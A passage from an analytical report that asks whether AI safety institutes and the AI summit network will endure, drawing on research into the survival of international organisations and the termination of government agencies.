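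The second American renaming, in autumn 2026, did not change these tasks. It followed Trump's "super intelligence" order of 29 September (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and Reuters was using the centre's present name by 12 October (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The official task list in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, has the same six items as in 2025, but "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" replaces two mentions of a particular NIST laboratory.

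In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then the British and American members had dropped "safety" from their own names, and the EU's member had never used it. The network's original mission statement covered research, testing, common guidance and the inclusion of countries at different levels of development. The new name mainly describes the first two, and the network has since published key practices and open questions on measurement. This looks like a change of emphasis, since no member government has said it was abolishing the other tasks.

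| Body and date | Dropped or given less weight | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, February 2025 | Bias and freedom of speech | Testing of advanced models, including for loss of control | Criminal misuse |
| US institute, June 2025 | Science of AI safety as a stated goal; work with civil society; coordination with allies on safety | Testing, guidelines, voluntary agreements with companies | Rival countries' systems, international competition, opposition to foreign regulation |
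| US institute, autumn 2026 | Nothing | All six tasks | Nothing |
| Institute network, December 2025 | "Safety" as the stated purpose | Joint research and testing | More emphasis on measurement |

### Adaptation or loss of purpose?

On one reading of the American changes, the institute survived because it adapted. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on AI policy, welcomed the 2025 mandate. Its president, Brad Carson, said the focus on security vulnerabilities and model evaluation showed that the administration understood innovation and security had to go together. In an opinion piece a month after the announcement, Carvao (2025) argued instead that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness.

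The centre's later work is better evidence than either reaction, and most of it suggests that the institute adapted. Under Biden, the institute had set up a task force on AI and national security with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, among others. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that the task force kept growing under CAISI and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. The institute was therefore already doing security work before Trump returned to office, and the new mandate made it a larger share of the institute's work.

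Testing also expanded. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release. The agreements built on earlier partnerships, which were renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directives. The agency would not have needed them if it had lost its original task entirely.

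The strongest evidence for a loss of purpose is that the centre stopped publishing findings, which members of Congress began to question in August 2026, according to ABC News. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to Lutnick that the centre had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Lutnick had added closely related work on foreign influence to the centre's official mandate a year earlier, but that did not keep the findings public.

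But the centre still publishes guidance. In December 2026 NIST was inviting comments on the centre's draft guidance for evaluating how much AI systems add to what people can do, and had just announced further guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. The centre now seems to publish advice on testing models more readily than its own test results. That is still a loss, because the public and other governments need those results to judge particular systems.

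On balance, the American institute adapted and kept its central task of testing models, but gave up part of the task's purpose. Its founders wanted the tests to support a shared science of safety, but they now serve mainly the US government and the companies that make the models. The British institute gave up much less, because its new mandate was closer to its old one and it still publishes results.

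It is harder to show that the changes saved either body. The British government had not threatened to close its institute. Nobody knows what Lutnick would have done with the American institute if it had kept its old mission, but he disliked the old approach, so the change plausibly helped. The Canadian institute survived without changing its name, which shows that a new name is not always necessary, though it faced easier conditions.

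The American case also fits the argument for narrow technical mandates slightly better than the argument for broad ones. The institute took on new tasks, as a broad body would, but the activity that continued through every change was testing models for dangerous capabilities, which administrations of both parties could use. The June 2026 bill in Congress also fits the narrow argument, because it would have kept such an agency inside NIST as a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" (House Science Committee, 2026).

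### Does a turn to security shorten an institute's life?

Security organisations have the highest mortality in the full count, but this does not show that an AI institute puts itself at greater risk by replacing "safety" with "security". The category consists of alliances, collective security organisations and disarmament organisations. The Warsaw Pact, a typical example, depended on a particular division of Europe, and its members had no further use for it when that division ended.

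An AI testing agency, by contrast, belongs to one government, so it has no members who could fall out with each other or change sides. Its usefulness also doesn't depend on a single enemy, because criminals, hostile states and faulty models can all create a need for testing. The full count classifies bodies by their main function, which for these institutes is still technical research. If they were international organisations, they would probably count as technical, whatever their names.

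The railway conference is a more useful warning than the alliances. Its work stayed technical, but the subject became strategically important and its members could no longer agree. A national institute can avoid that problem, and a security mission may help it keep its government's support. The institute network is more exposed, because its members' missions can conflict. The American centre has instructions to guard against foreign regulation of American technology, while the EU AI Office, another member, enforces such regulation. Members can still cooperate on technical work if they keep it separate from the dispute. Measurement is a sensible subject for that work, because governments that disagree about how to regulate a model may still want to measure its abilities the same way.

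## Do staff and money of its own keep a body alive?

International organisations with more than fifty permanent staff are much less likely to die than smaller ones. This is the clearest result in research on which features help organisations survive, but it does not show that staff are the cause, since governments may give more staff to organisations they already mean to keep. Researchers know less about the effect of money, because they have mostly measured member states' economies rather than the organisations' own budgets.

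### More than fifty staff

Debre and Dijkstra called an organisation large if it had more than fifty permanent staff, partly because fifty was about the median in their sample of 150. This threshold also marks a difference in what officials do. A small secretariat prepares meetings, translates documents and gives legal advice, while a larger one can also have policy divisions that help write and carry out decisions.

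Staff numbers ranged from zero to the EU's 43,000 and did not simply rise with the number of members. An organisation for plant and animal health founded by eight Latin American countries has 300 staff, while the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on arms exports, has 13.

A coefficient β in a Cox model converts into a hazard ratio as follows:

hazard ratio = e^β

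The coefficients for a large staff range from −1.46 to −2.32, or hazard ratios of 0.23 to 0.10. At any given age, a large organisation's risk of death was about a tenth to a quarter of a small one's. The ranges in the last column follow from the published standard errors.

| Model of death | Coefficient for large staff | Hazard, as a share of a small organisation's | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
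| All features, 1815–2014 | −1.46 | 23% | 7% to 80% |
| All features, 1945–2014 | −2.22 | 11% | 2% to 59% |
| Staff and outside conditions only, 1945–2014 | −2.31 | 10% | 2% to 46% |
| All features, each flexibility clause separate, 1945–2014 | −2.32 | 10% | 2% to 61% |

Suppose, for illustration, that small organisations had a constant 2% chance of ceasing to exist each year. About 36% of them would last fifty years. If the annual risk were a quarter as high, about 78% would last that long, and if it were a tenth as high, about 90% would.

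The confidence intervals are wide because so few large organisations have died. Of the 36 deaths in the sample, only four were of large organisations: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation COMECON, and the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics. It took a major shock to end three of them: German rearmament for the Rhineland Commission, the Second World War for the League, and the end of the Cold War for COMECON. If four of the other 32 were in fact large, the number of large organisations that died would double.

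Poor records may make a large staff look more protective than it was. Debre and Dijkstra found exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had failed. They recorded an organisation as small if other sources gave no sign of a sizeable staff, so a forgotten body with sixty officials could have entered the data as a small organisation that died.

Organisations may also shed staff as they decline, so a small staff could be a symptom of approaching death. The data give one staff category per organisation, normally from its last entry in the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, so such a decline might not show up in them. But when Debre and Dijkstra checked older editions, going back to the 1950s, they found only two organisations whose staff had shrunk. Six had grown from small to large, and nearly all the others had stayed in the same category. Late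 staff cuts therefore probably explain little of the result.

Organisations with a large staff were not protected from being replaced by a new one. Debre and Dijkstra expected this, because officials often help to set up the successor and may get jobs there. Officials have much more to lose if their organisation ends and nothing replaces it.

### Do the rules in a treaty help?

Governments often write flexibility into a treaty so that an organisation can cope with surprises, for example by letting members withdraw, providing for amendments or allowing decisions by majority vote. Debre and Dijkstra found that a combined score for flexibility had no significant effect on whether organisations died or were replaced, although they had expected flexibility to help organisations survive. Withdrawal and amendment clauses also had no significant effect when tested separately. One reason may be that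 most treaties follow similar templates, which leaves few inflexible organisations to compare with the rest.

Majority voting was a partial exception, associated with a higher risk of death at first and a lower risk later. Based on the published coefficients, the turning point came at about 12 or 13 years. Of the 60 organisations in the sample that used majority voting, 12 died, at an average age of 15. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that voting coalitions may take time to settle, after which a majority can break a deadlock that would paralyse an organisation run by consensus.

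Debre and Dijkstra also tested institutionalisation, meaning how much governments have invested in an organisation's structure and powers, such as the power to arbitrate disputes or put pressure on members to comply. Organisations with medium or high institutionalisation had about a fifth of the risk of replacement that weakly institutionalised ones had, although the sample contained only 16 replacements. Institutionalisation had no significant effect on death. Their explanation is that governments that want a new organisation must negotiate its powers all over again, while past investment gives governments that want no organisation at all little reason to keep the old one.

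Other data cast doubt on the null result for death. Among 448 formal organisations that existed between 1970 and 2014, the more independent ones were less likely to die. The independence score gave one point each for a secretariat, a way to settle disputes, a way to monitor members and a way to enforce rules. This dataset contains 73 deaths, about twice as many as in the sample of 150, so weaker effects are easier to detect. But since a secretariat earns one of the four points, the score may also reflect part of the effect of having staff.

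Both datasets cover only formal organisations, so they do not show whether having no treaty to amend helps the AI summit series.

### Good staff with freedom to act

The number of officials is a poor guide to how good they are or whether member states let them do their work. Gray tested both in her study of seventy economic organisations, which she classed as living, zombie or dead.

She scored autonomy from 0 to 5. An organisation scored 0 if it had no institutions above the member states, 2 if it had institutions that could gather information and give advice, 4 if they could veto proposals, and 5 if they were the main decision-makers. She based the scores on what the institutions did in practice, because many treaties grant powers that member states never let the institutions use.

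Staff quality was harder to measure, so Gray used the appeal of the secretariat's host city as a stand-in. The US State Department pays its employees extra to work in difficult places, and publishes the rates. She assumed that the higher a city's rate relative to others in the region, the harder it would be to recruit good people there. For example, two African economic organisations share many of the same potential recruits. The Southern African Development Community is based in Gaborone, Botswana, where the State Department paid no supplement. The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa is in Lusaka, Zambia, where the supplement rose from 10% of salary in 1997 to 20% in 2007.

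Organisations with more autonomy, or in more attractive cities, were more likely to be alive than to be zombies or dead. When Gray tested zombie and dead organisations separately, those in less attractive cities were more likely to be zombies, and those with little autonomy were more likely to be dead. It was not clear whether an unattractive city also made death more likely, or whether low autonomy also made zombie status more likely. Perhaps an organisation that cannot recruit well can still hold meetings, while member states have little reason to keep paying for one they have never allowed to do much.

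The Caribbean Community shows how a secretariat can lose its ability to recruit good staff. Its members put the secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, to recognise the part Guyana's prime minister had played in founding the Community. Guyana was then about as well off as its neighbours, but it later became one of the poorest countries in the hemisphere, and Georgetown became dangerous. A report that the organisation commissioned in 2012 found that it had once attracted the best candidates but was now struggling to fill senior posts. Young professionals stayed just long enough to improve their CVs, and many of the committed senior officials were past retirement age.

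However, hardship pay is a rough measure of talent. Crime, poverty and unstable politics make a city unattractive, but they may also reduce trade directly, and Gray's definition of a living organisation depends on trade. She controlled for the size of members' economies and for conflict between them, which should reduce the problem but not remove it. Her results also held up when she measured a city's appeal by its flight connections.

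Officials with little autonomy can still help a body survive. *How international organizations can resist political shocks* (2022), an article on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, credits the UN Population Fund's staff with a crucial part in helping the fund survive threats to its existence and grow, even though its secretariat has little autonomy. A common tactic of such secretariats is to shame the governments that attack them.

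### What officials do when their organisation is threatened

Some large organisations defend themselves better than others. In *The Survival of International Organizations*, a 2025 book with six case studies and more than 100 interviews, Dijkstra, von Allwörden and colleagues found that some officials fought hard to keep their organisations relevant while others were much more cautious. What officials could do depended on the quality of their leaders, their organisation's structure and their connections outside it.

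*Donald Trump and the survival strategies of international organisations* (Dijkstra, von Allwörden and colleagues, 2022), an earlier article by the same four researchers, describes three of these responses in detail. It draws on interviews with 67 officials and experts about the first Trump administration. The article distinguishes between adapting to a hostile government's demands and resisting them, either of which officials can do through words or actions. Officials can also combine these strategies, as NATO's did.

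Trump demanded higher defence spending from the other NATO allies and better relations with Russia. The allies could compromise on spending, but a softer line on Russia would have undermined the alliance's purpose. So Jens Stoltenberg, the secretary-general, accommodated the demand on spending and quietly resisted the one on Russia.

Stoltenberg urged the allies to spend more on defence and gave Trump the credit when they did. At the 2018 summit, when Trump was close to announcing that the United States would leave NATO, Stoltenberg turned a working meeting on Ukraine and Georgia into a crisis meeting about spending. He and his staff also helped negotiate a new formula for NATO's own budget, under which Germany would pay as much as the United States. The change was largely symbolic, but it gave Trump another success to point to. Stoltenberg then appeared on Fox News, Trump's preferred channel,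 and credited him with an extra $100 billion in allied defence spending.

Stoltenberg said as little as possible about Russia in front of Trump. After three of their six meetings, he did not mention Russia policy to the press. Before the 2018 summit, NATO officials and American diplomats pressed the allies to agree on the final declaration early, so that Trump could not derail its measures on Russia. Stoltenberg's office also kept in close touch with sympathetic officials at the Pentagon and the National Security Council. By the end of 2019, Trump was saying that NATO served a "great purpose".

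NATO's officials had several advantages. Stoltenberg was a former prime minister, he chaired the alliance's main council, and about 1,000 international staff answered to him. He also had allies in Washington and in most other member governments.

The secretariat of the UN climate convention had about 450 staff but fewer formal powers and a less prominent leader. When Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, the secretariat issued a factual statement about the withdrawal procedure and left the arguing to others. It had spent years building links with cities, companies and campaign groups, many of which promised to keep to the agreement's targets. A coalition of American supporters offered to cover part of the US contribution to the secretariat's budget.

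The World Trade Organization (WTO) did much less. The United States blocked the appointment of judges to its Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, until too few were left to hear a case. The WTO's director-general, Roberto Azevêdo, stayed neutral in public. The Appellate Body had its own secretariat, which he did not fully control, and the WTO had few supporters in Washington. The WTO survived, but the Appellate Body was still not functioning when Dijkstra and colleagues published their article.

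All three organisations were far above the fifty-staff threshold, so size alone cannot explain why they fared so differently. CORDIS's *Who gets to live forever?*, the EU's summary of the research project behind these studies, similarly concludes that well-staffed organisations coped better with the Covid-19 pandemic than understaffed ones, but that officials also needed capable leaders, a clear structure and outside support.

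### Do staff bring survival, or does support bring staff?

Strong states may give large secretariats to the organisations they value most, which they would have kept anyway. A large staff would then reflect their support rather than help the organisation survive.

The figures could be misleading. Suppose governments value 60 of 100 organisations and give those large staffs and the others small ones. Over the next fifty years they close three of the 60, or 5%, and 16 of the other 40, or 40%. Small organisations would close at eight times the rate of large ones even if no official had ever done anything to save an organisation.

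Debre and Dijkstra accept this as a good argument and say they "do not pick sides". They claim only to have found a relationship between staff size and survival, and leave its cause to later research.

Gray offers more of a defence, arguing that governments do not have to create an international organisation, so they would hardly rent a building and hire staff for one they expected to fail. They also cannot foresee everything that will affect it. The Caribbean governments, for example, did not choose Georgetown to weaken their secretariat. Autonomy still mattered when Gray accounted for how similarly members voted at the UN, which she did in case governments that disagreed had set up weak organisations on purpose.

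This is a good answer to the claim that governments design some organisations to fail, but a less convincing one to the claim that they favour some over others. A government can found ten organisations in good faith and still care far more about two of them, and those two will probably get more staff, authority and protection later.

Most organisations stay either above or below fifty staff throughout their lives, so their size mainly reflects early decisions. A recent surge of support therefore cannot explain most of the difference in survival. But governments that were generous at the start may have remained so for decades, and the data do not separate the effect of their continuing support from that of the staff they paid for.

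The case studies show officials doing things that could plausibly save an organisation, which makes a causal effect more likely, but they cannot show how much those actions mattered. NATO's staff succeeded partly because most allies and much of the American government already wanted the alliance to last, and Dijkstra and colleagues say they did not set out to prove that officials' responses decided the outcome.

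Some of the effect is probably real, and some probably reflects support that was already there. A large staff would be a good sign in either case, so the distinction matters much less to a forecaster than to someone hoping to save a body by hiring people. New staff would not bring the political support that usually comes with a large staff.

A large staff and strong early support don't always keep an organisation alive. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) examines the rare cases in which governments dissolved a major organisation, to find the limits of the usual explanations of why such bodies last.

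### What researchers know about money

No survival model described here includes an organisation's own budget. Debre and Dijkstra looked instead at changes in the total economic output of an organisation's members, adjusted for the number of members. They expected governments with shrinking economies to cut their contributions, and some organisations to die as a result. They found no significant effect on death or replacement.

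The dataset of 448 organisations allows a better test because it records currency, banking and government debt crises in the member states. Organisations whose members had more crises were more likely to survive. An organisation whose members had no crises had an estimated 86% chance of lasting sixty years, compared with 97% for one whose members had six or seven crises a year between them. Among organisations with an economic mandate, the estimates were 70% and 97%.

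The model takes the number of members into account. This matters because organisations with many members tend to have higher crisis counts and also to last longer. The result also held when the researchers divided the number of crises by a measure of membership size. Their explanation is that a crisis reduces what governments can afford but increases their need for help. The International Monetary Fund, for example, seemed to be losing its purpose in the mid-2000s, but after the 2008 financial crisis its members gave it more money and more to do.

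This gives little reason to expect AI bodies to last. The study found no clear effect for organisations that dealt only with technical, security or social matters, and a banking crisis would not obviously increase demand for AI testing. An incident caused by AI might, but the study did not cover such crises.

The results also don't show that an organisation can manage without money, because a country in recession may keep paying a small subscription and a rich one may refuse to pay for political reasons. To test the effect of money directly, researchers would need to know each organisation's yearly budget, where the money came from and whether it arrived. They would also struggle to separate cause from effect, as with staff. Gray describes members of dying organisations who stop paying their dues and send less senior delegates, but this often happens because the organisation has already failed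 to achieve much.

Individual cases suggest that an organisation can survive a sudden loss of money if other funders can replace it. In 2018 the United States said it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, which threatened the agency's work across the Middle East. According to Debre and Dijkstra, the agency's staff lobbied other governments to pledge more, and the agency kept going. Organisations can also survive by shrinking until conditions improve. The Central American Common Market went through severe budget cuts in the 1980s, when its members were in economic crisis, and then gained new powers in the early 1990s.

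Both of these organisations had several governments to turn to. A national AI safety institute usually depends on one.

### The staff and budgets of the AI institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is well above the fifty-staff line. It says it has more than 100 technical staff alone, including senior people who came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The UK government, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), called its testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world. The institute also has more than £15 million for research grants, separate from what it spends on its own researchers.

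The institute's staff have tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, the science department that housed the institute until July 2026. This work gives the government a practical reason to keep the institute, apart from anything its officials may do to defend it.

The American centre has much less. Its appropriation for fiscal 2026, which ended in September, was capped at $10 million. If each employee cost $200,000 a year in salary and overheads, that would pay for fifty people and leave nothing for computing. The actual number of staff could be higher or lower, because the centre also draws on other staff at NIST, its parent agency, but the cap is consistent with ABC News's description of a tiny division. Even if Congress passed the bill to put the centre into law, it would still have to vote money for it each year.

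Canada promised its institute more stable funding, setting aside C$50 million over five years in the 2024 federal budget. A multi-year commitment can keep an institute going through a change of prime minister, as it has in Canada so far, but a later government can still change the budget.

These figures can't be strictly ranked because the British number covers technical staff, the American one is a limit on a single year's spending, and the Canadian one is a five-year plan. They do show that the British institute can spare people for work outside its own laboratory, which matters for the international bodies described below.

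The fifty-staff line also doesn't apply directly to a national institute. If one member government turns hostile, the officials of an international organisation can seek support from the many others. An institute's staff answer to a single government, which can move them to another office or give them different work. The general argument that officials fight for their employer still applies. Debre and Dijkstra take it partly from the political scientist Herbert Kaufman, who was writing about government agencies within one country.

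Gray's point about talent may apply even more to the institutes than to the organisations she studied. A regional trade secretariat competes for staff mainly with other secretariats, while an AI safety institute competes with the companies whose models it tests, which can pay far more. An institute that lost its best researchers could keep its name, its offices and most of its staff and still be unable to examine a new model properly. It would then resemble one of Gray's zombies, but a count of its staff would not show this.

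### Who does the work between the summits?

The AI summit series has no staff between meetings, and each host pays most of the cost of its summit. Afterwards, the officials who organised it can return to other duties, and the next host starts with a different team.

This leaves the summit series without the kind of defender described in research on secretariats. Debre and Dijkstra left temporary staff and consultants out of their count because they have less of a personal stake in an organisation's survival, and the same reasoning applies to officials who spend a year preparing one summit. If no government offered to host the next meeting, nobody would lose a job. Nobody like Stoltenberg would have a permanent office and a reason to keep calling ministers until one agreed to host.

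The institute network is slightly better off, because its members are institutes with permanent staff. Members contribute their staff's time, so the network's capacity depends on theirs and can shrink because of decisions that have nothing to do with the network. Dijkstra (2026) points out in *Second Attempt at America First* that the second Trump administration is weakening the domestic agencies that supply international organisations with expertise. The network gets nearly all its expertise from such agencies.

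Governments at the Bletchley summit requested the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on AI risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the 2025 edition, according to the British trade association techUK (2025). Most of the writers were outside academics and other experts. Staff from the British institute and from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, provided the secretariat, and the British government published the report.

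| Body | Staff | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | More than 100 technical staff | British government |
| US institute | Small; no comparable count | US Congress, up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 |
| Canadian institute | No comparable count | Canadian government, C$50 million planned over five years |
| AI summit series | None of its own | Mainly each host government |
| Institute network | None of its own; Britain coordinates | Each member, through its own institute |
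| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Outside experts, with a secretariat from the UK institute and Mila | British government, at least for its own staff and for publication |

Britain supplies much of the permanent staff behind the international work, although neither the network nor the report is formally British. This has helped both of them operate without a treaty or a budget of their own, but it also makes them depend on one national institute. If a British government cut the institute's staff or told them to focus on domestic work, the network could lose its coordinator and the report could lose part of its secretariat at the same time.

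## What happens to a national institute when the government changes?

In the United States, a government agency is more likely to close once a president from the other party takes office, and more likely still if no law established it. British studies disagree about whether a change of government matters. The American and British AI safety institutes have both outlived the governments that founded them, but neither has a law of its own. The American institute has lost two directors since April 2026, and its officials reportedly now answer to the White House.

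### How often do agencies close?

In the first well-known count of disappearing government agencies, *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies inside American executive departments in 1923 with those of 1973 and found that 27 had disappeared. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen put this at 15% of the 1923 agencies in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (2010). Spread evenly over fifty years, that is a risk of about 0.3% a year.

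*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found a much higher closure rate. It used the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory that lists closed agencies in an appendix, to follow 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 had closed. The article gives this share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Lewis's data cover 6,550 agency-years, so about 3.8% of existing agencies closed in an average year, roughly twelve times Kaufman's rate.

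The two studies give such different impressions mainly because Kaufman's method missed short-lived agencies. An agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1950 would appear on neither of his lists. The agencies on his 1923 list had already survived their early years, and many carried out core functions of the state. Kaufman admitted that his selection leaned "heavily in favor of continuity". He also left out independent agencies, which may be less durable than those inside a department. Lewis followed each agency from its creation, so one that lasted two years counted as much as one that lasted fifty.

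Lewis quotes Kaufman's result as 27 closures among 421 agencies, or 6%. That larger total appears to include agencies founded after 1923 that still existed in 1973, none of which could have counted as closures.

Later studies of other groups of agencies also found that most of them had closed.

| Study | Bodies followed | Share that ended | Main predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | US agencies in executive departments, 1923 and 1973 | 15% of those alive in 1923 | Ability to adapt, suggested but not tested |
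| Lewis | 426 US agencies created 1946–1997 | 59% | A president from the other party; no statute |
| Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events* | 398 of the same agencies, without temporary ones | 57% | Age, legal origin, unified government, budget surplus |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 US agencies created 1933–1936 | 75% by 2007 | Legal and organisational design, with effects that change over time |
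| Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* | 723 British arm's-length bodies, 1985–2008 | 58% | Type of body, its purpose, right-wing government |

National agencies therefore seem much more likely to cease to exist in a given year than formal intergovernmental organisations, for which the risk was about 0.9% a year in their first decade. But even at Lewis's average rate, 89% of agencies would last three years, so the age of the oldest AI safety institutes is weak evidence that they will endure.

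Lewis counted an agency as terminated only if it disappeared along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. By that definition, the American and British institutes have both survived. The American institute has changed its name and functions but remains inside NIST. The British one has changed its name and ministry but kept most of its functions. If the White House took over the American institute completely, it would probably count as terminated.

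His results apply to AI safety institutes only by analogy, because he excluded research institutions and offices too small to appear in the *Manual*. An AI safety institute might have been excluded for either reason.

### Why a change of government is dangerous

Opponents of an agency usually fail to stop its creation, but an election can later give them the power to close it. Lewis found that an agency's hazard of termination was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the founding president. The hazard was also about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress, because the agency's defenders then controlled neither branch.

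These results give a rough estimate for the American institute. Joe Biden's administration founded it in November 2023, when Republicans already controlled the House of Representatives. In January 2025 it therefore faced an unfriendly president and a unified government, but no change of party in the House. Lewis also found a higher hazard under Republican presidents. Multiplying the three effects gives a hazard four to five times as high under Trump as under Biden.

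That is a large increase in a low risk. Suppose, for illustration, that it raised the institute's risk of closure to 15% a year. The institute would still have had about a 72% chance of surviving Trump's first two years, so its survival does not show that there was no danger.

An agency's legal form determines how easily its opponents can undo it. A minister can usually undo what an earlier minister set up, and a president can revoke a predecessor's order. Repealing an American statute takes a vote in both houses of Congress, and normally the president's signature. An agency with its own statute also deals regularly with the committees that write its law and approve its funding, so it has more chances to win allies on them.

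Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to be terminated as those created by executive action. Carpenter and Lewis separated executive action by type, and their coefficients imply that agencies created by a department's own order had about twice the termination hazard of statutory agencies, and those created by presidential order nearly three times. Kaufman had found no difference between statutory agencies and others, but few agencies in his sample had been terminated.

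The contrast is greatest among the agencies of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Boin and colleagues found that agencies created by executive or departmental order lasted 8.5 years on average, compared with 36.9 years for those created by law. However, only eight agencies were created by order. The sample also included eight relief organisations, which lasted 8.1 years on average, so some agencies may have closed because their emergency work ended.

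As with staff, some of the apparent benefit of a statute probably comes from the support that produced it, because Congress is more likely to pass a law for an agency that many of its members want.

An agency can also close while the party that created it is in power. Of the New Deal agencies that closed, 83% did so while the Democrats, who had created them, held both the presidency and Congress. Just over half of New Deal agencies were gone within twelve years, before Republicans held either. The Japanese and Canadian institutes therefore faced less risk when their founders handed over to colleagues from their own parties, but they could still have been closed.

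### When is an agency most at risk?

Carpenter and Lewis explain the timing with a model of how politicians learn. A politician cannot directly observe whether an agency is competent and loyal, and learns mainly from scandals and failures, which are rare. Because closing an agency is costly and hard to reverse, it makes sense to wait for more evidence. The politician closes the agency only when the expected harm from keeping it exceeds the cost of closing it plus the value of waiting.

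This model predicts that an agency's risk of termination is low just after founding, when there is little evidence to act on. The risk then rises as bad news accumulates about the worst agencies, and falls once most of those have gone. The data broadly fit this pattern, with the risk peaking at about five years in the raw figures and somewhere between five and twelve years in the statistical models. A version that estimates each year separately shows no clear difference between year two and year five.

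The American and British institutes are three years old and probably entering the most dangerous period. They will turn five in November 2028, the month of the next American presidential election.

The same study found that agencies were more likely to survive when the government ran a large deficit. With a constant deficit, an agency's chance of lasting fifty years was more than 15 percentage points higher than with a constant surplus. Carpenter and Lewis argue that closing an agency costs money at first, because the government must pay off staff, move programmes elsewhere and buy its supporters' agreement. This seems less relevant to an AI safety institute, which is cheap to run and would be cheap to close.

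Lewis found no clear evidence that a separate line in the federal budget or a larger budget protects an agency. This is some reason not to assume that money protects a national agency the way a large staff seems to protect an international organisation.

### Does the same hold in Britain?

Greasley and Hanretty found that British governments were no more likely to close a public body when they stood further politically from the government that had founded it. They used budget speeches to estimate this distance. A typical increase in it left the hazard of termination unchanged, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% lower to 12% higher. They had expected a new British government to close its opponents' agencies more easily than an American president can, since a British government with a majority can usually pass any law it wants.

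A new British government might keep its predecessor's agencies for several reasons. British governments may not build their party's preferences into agencies as American ones do, or each party may hold back for fear that the other will retaliate. Agencies may also adjust to a new government well enough to make closure unnecessary. The last explanation fits the British AI institute, which changed its name and dropped its work on bias within eight months of Labour's victory.

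An important weakness of the study is that the governing party changed only once between 1985 and 2008, in 1997, so the data contain only one real test of what happens when opponents take over. Right-wing governments did close more bodies than left-wing ones, at least when public debt was not high. Bodies with executive powers or the status of a separate department were about half as likely as advisory bodies to be closed at any given time.

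O'Leary (2015) examined a second change of party, in 2010, after which the coalition government culled public bodies. Advisory bodies were five times as likely as other types to be listed for abolition or merger, and again political turnover had no significant effect. According to Civil Service World's *'Disruptive and damaging to morale'*, the number of advisory bodies fell from 500 in 2010 to just over 100 about twelve years later.

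Neither study covers executive agencies, which carry out government work under a minister and are more like the AI institute. *The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, covers these agencies from 1989 to 2012 and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about politics. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and the replacements performed no better. Agencies that depended less on the government's annual budget were somewhat less likely to close.

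The two results are compatible if the main threat in Britain is a new minister's wish to make a mark rather than hostility between parties. A reshuffle could then threaten an institute as much as an election could. Good work would also offer limited protection, which is a problem for the British institute because its defenders mostly point to its technical record.

In Britain, a law can make an agency harder to close without protecting everything it does. Parliament passed a law in 1999 to create the Food Standards Agency, after a decade of food scares had damaged public trust. After the 2010 election, newspapers reported that the new government might abolish it. The agency survived, but ministers took back responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food was correctly described. When horse meat was later found in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office linked the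 scandal to those changes.

### An agency with a law and no money

The Office of Technology Assessment shows that a statute can do little to protect an agency if its opponents control its budget. In 1972, Congress passed a law creating the office within the legislative branch to advise lawmakers on the effects of science and technology.

Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994. They had promised to cut government, and their leaders presented closing the office as a saving in Congress's own budget. Carpenter and Lewis add that many Republicans resented its expansion into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care. The Democratic majority had overlooked this expansion, but the expansion made the office vulnerable when the majority changed.

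Congress stopped funding the office, which closed in 1995, but did not repeal the 1972 act that created it. The office continued to exist in law, without staff or work. Lewis sensibly counts it as terminated in 1995.

This method was easier than repeal because an agency's money normally runs out unless Congress votes for more. An agency's supporters therefore have to win every year, and a single loss can close it. The office did not even face a hostile White House, since President Bill Clinton was a Democrat.

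The same Congress targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department, with different results. It denied the Bureau of Mines its appropriation, and within three months the bureau had closed and more than 1,200 people had lost their jobs. The National Biological Service lost its independence, but most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. The Geological Survey, founded in 1879, continued much as before.

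Carpenter and Lewis considered whether budget cuts might effectively end agencies without formally closing them. They left such cases out of their data, arguing that these were rare and often led to formal termination anyway. An AI safety institute could be an exception, since a small budget might keep its office open but not pay for tests of the newest models.

### What the institutes rest on in law

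The British, American and Japanese institutes all began as executive decisions. The South Korean institute and the EU AI Office have since gained some backing in law, in different forms.

| Body | Home | Legal footing | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | Executive decision; no act of its own | A decision by ministers |
| US institute | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Executive decision; bill to put it into law | A decision by the administration, or no money from Congress |
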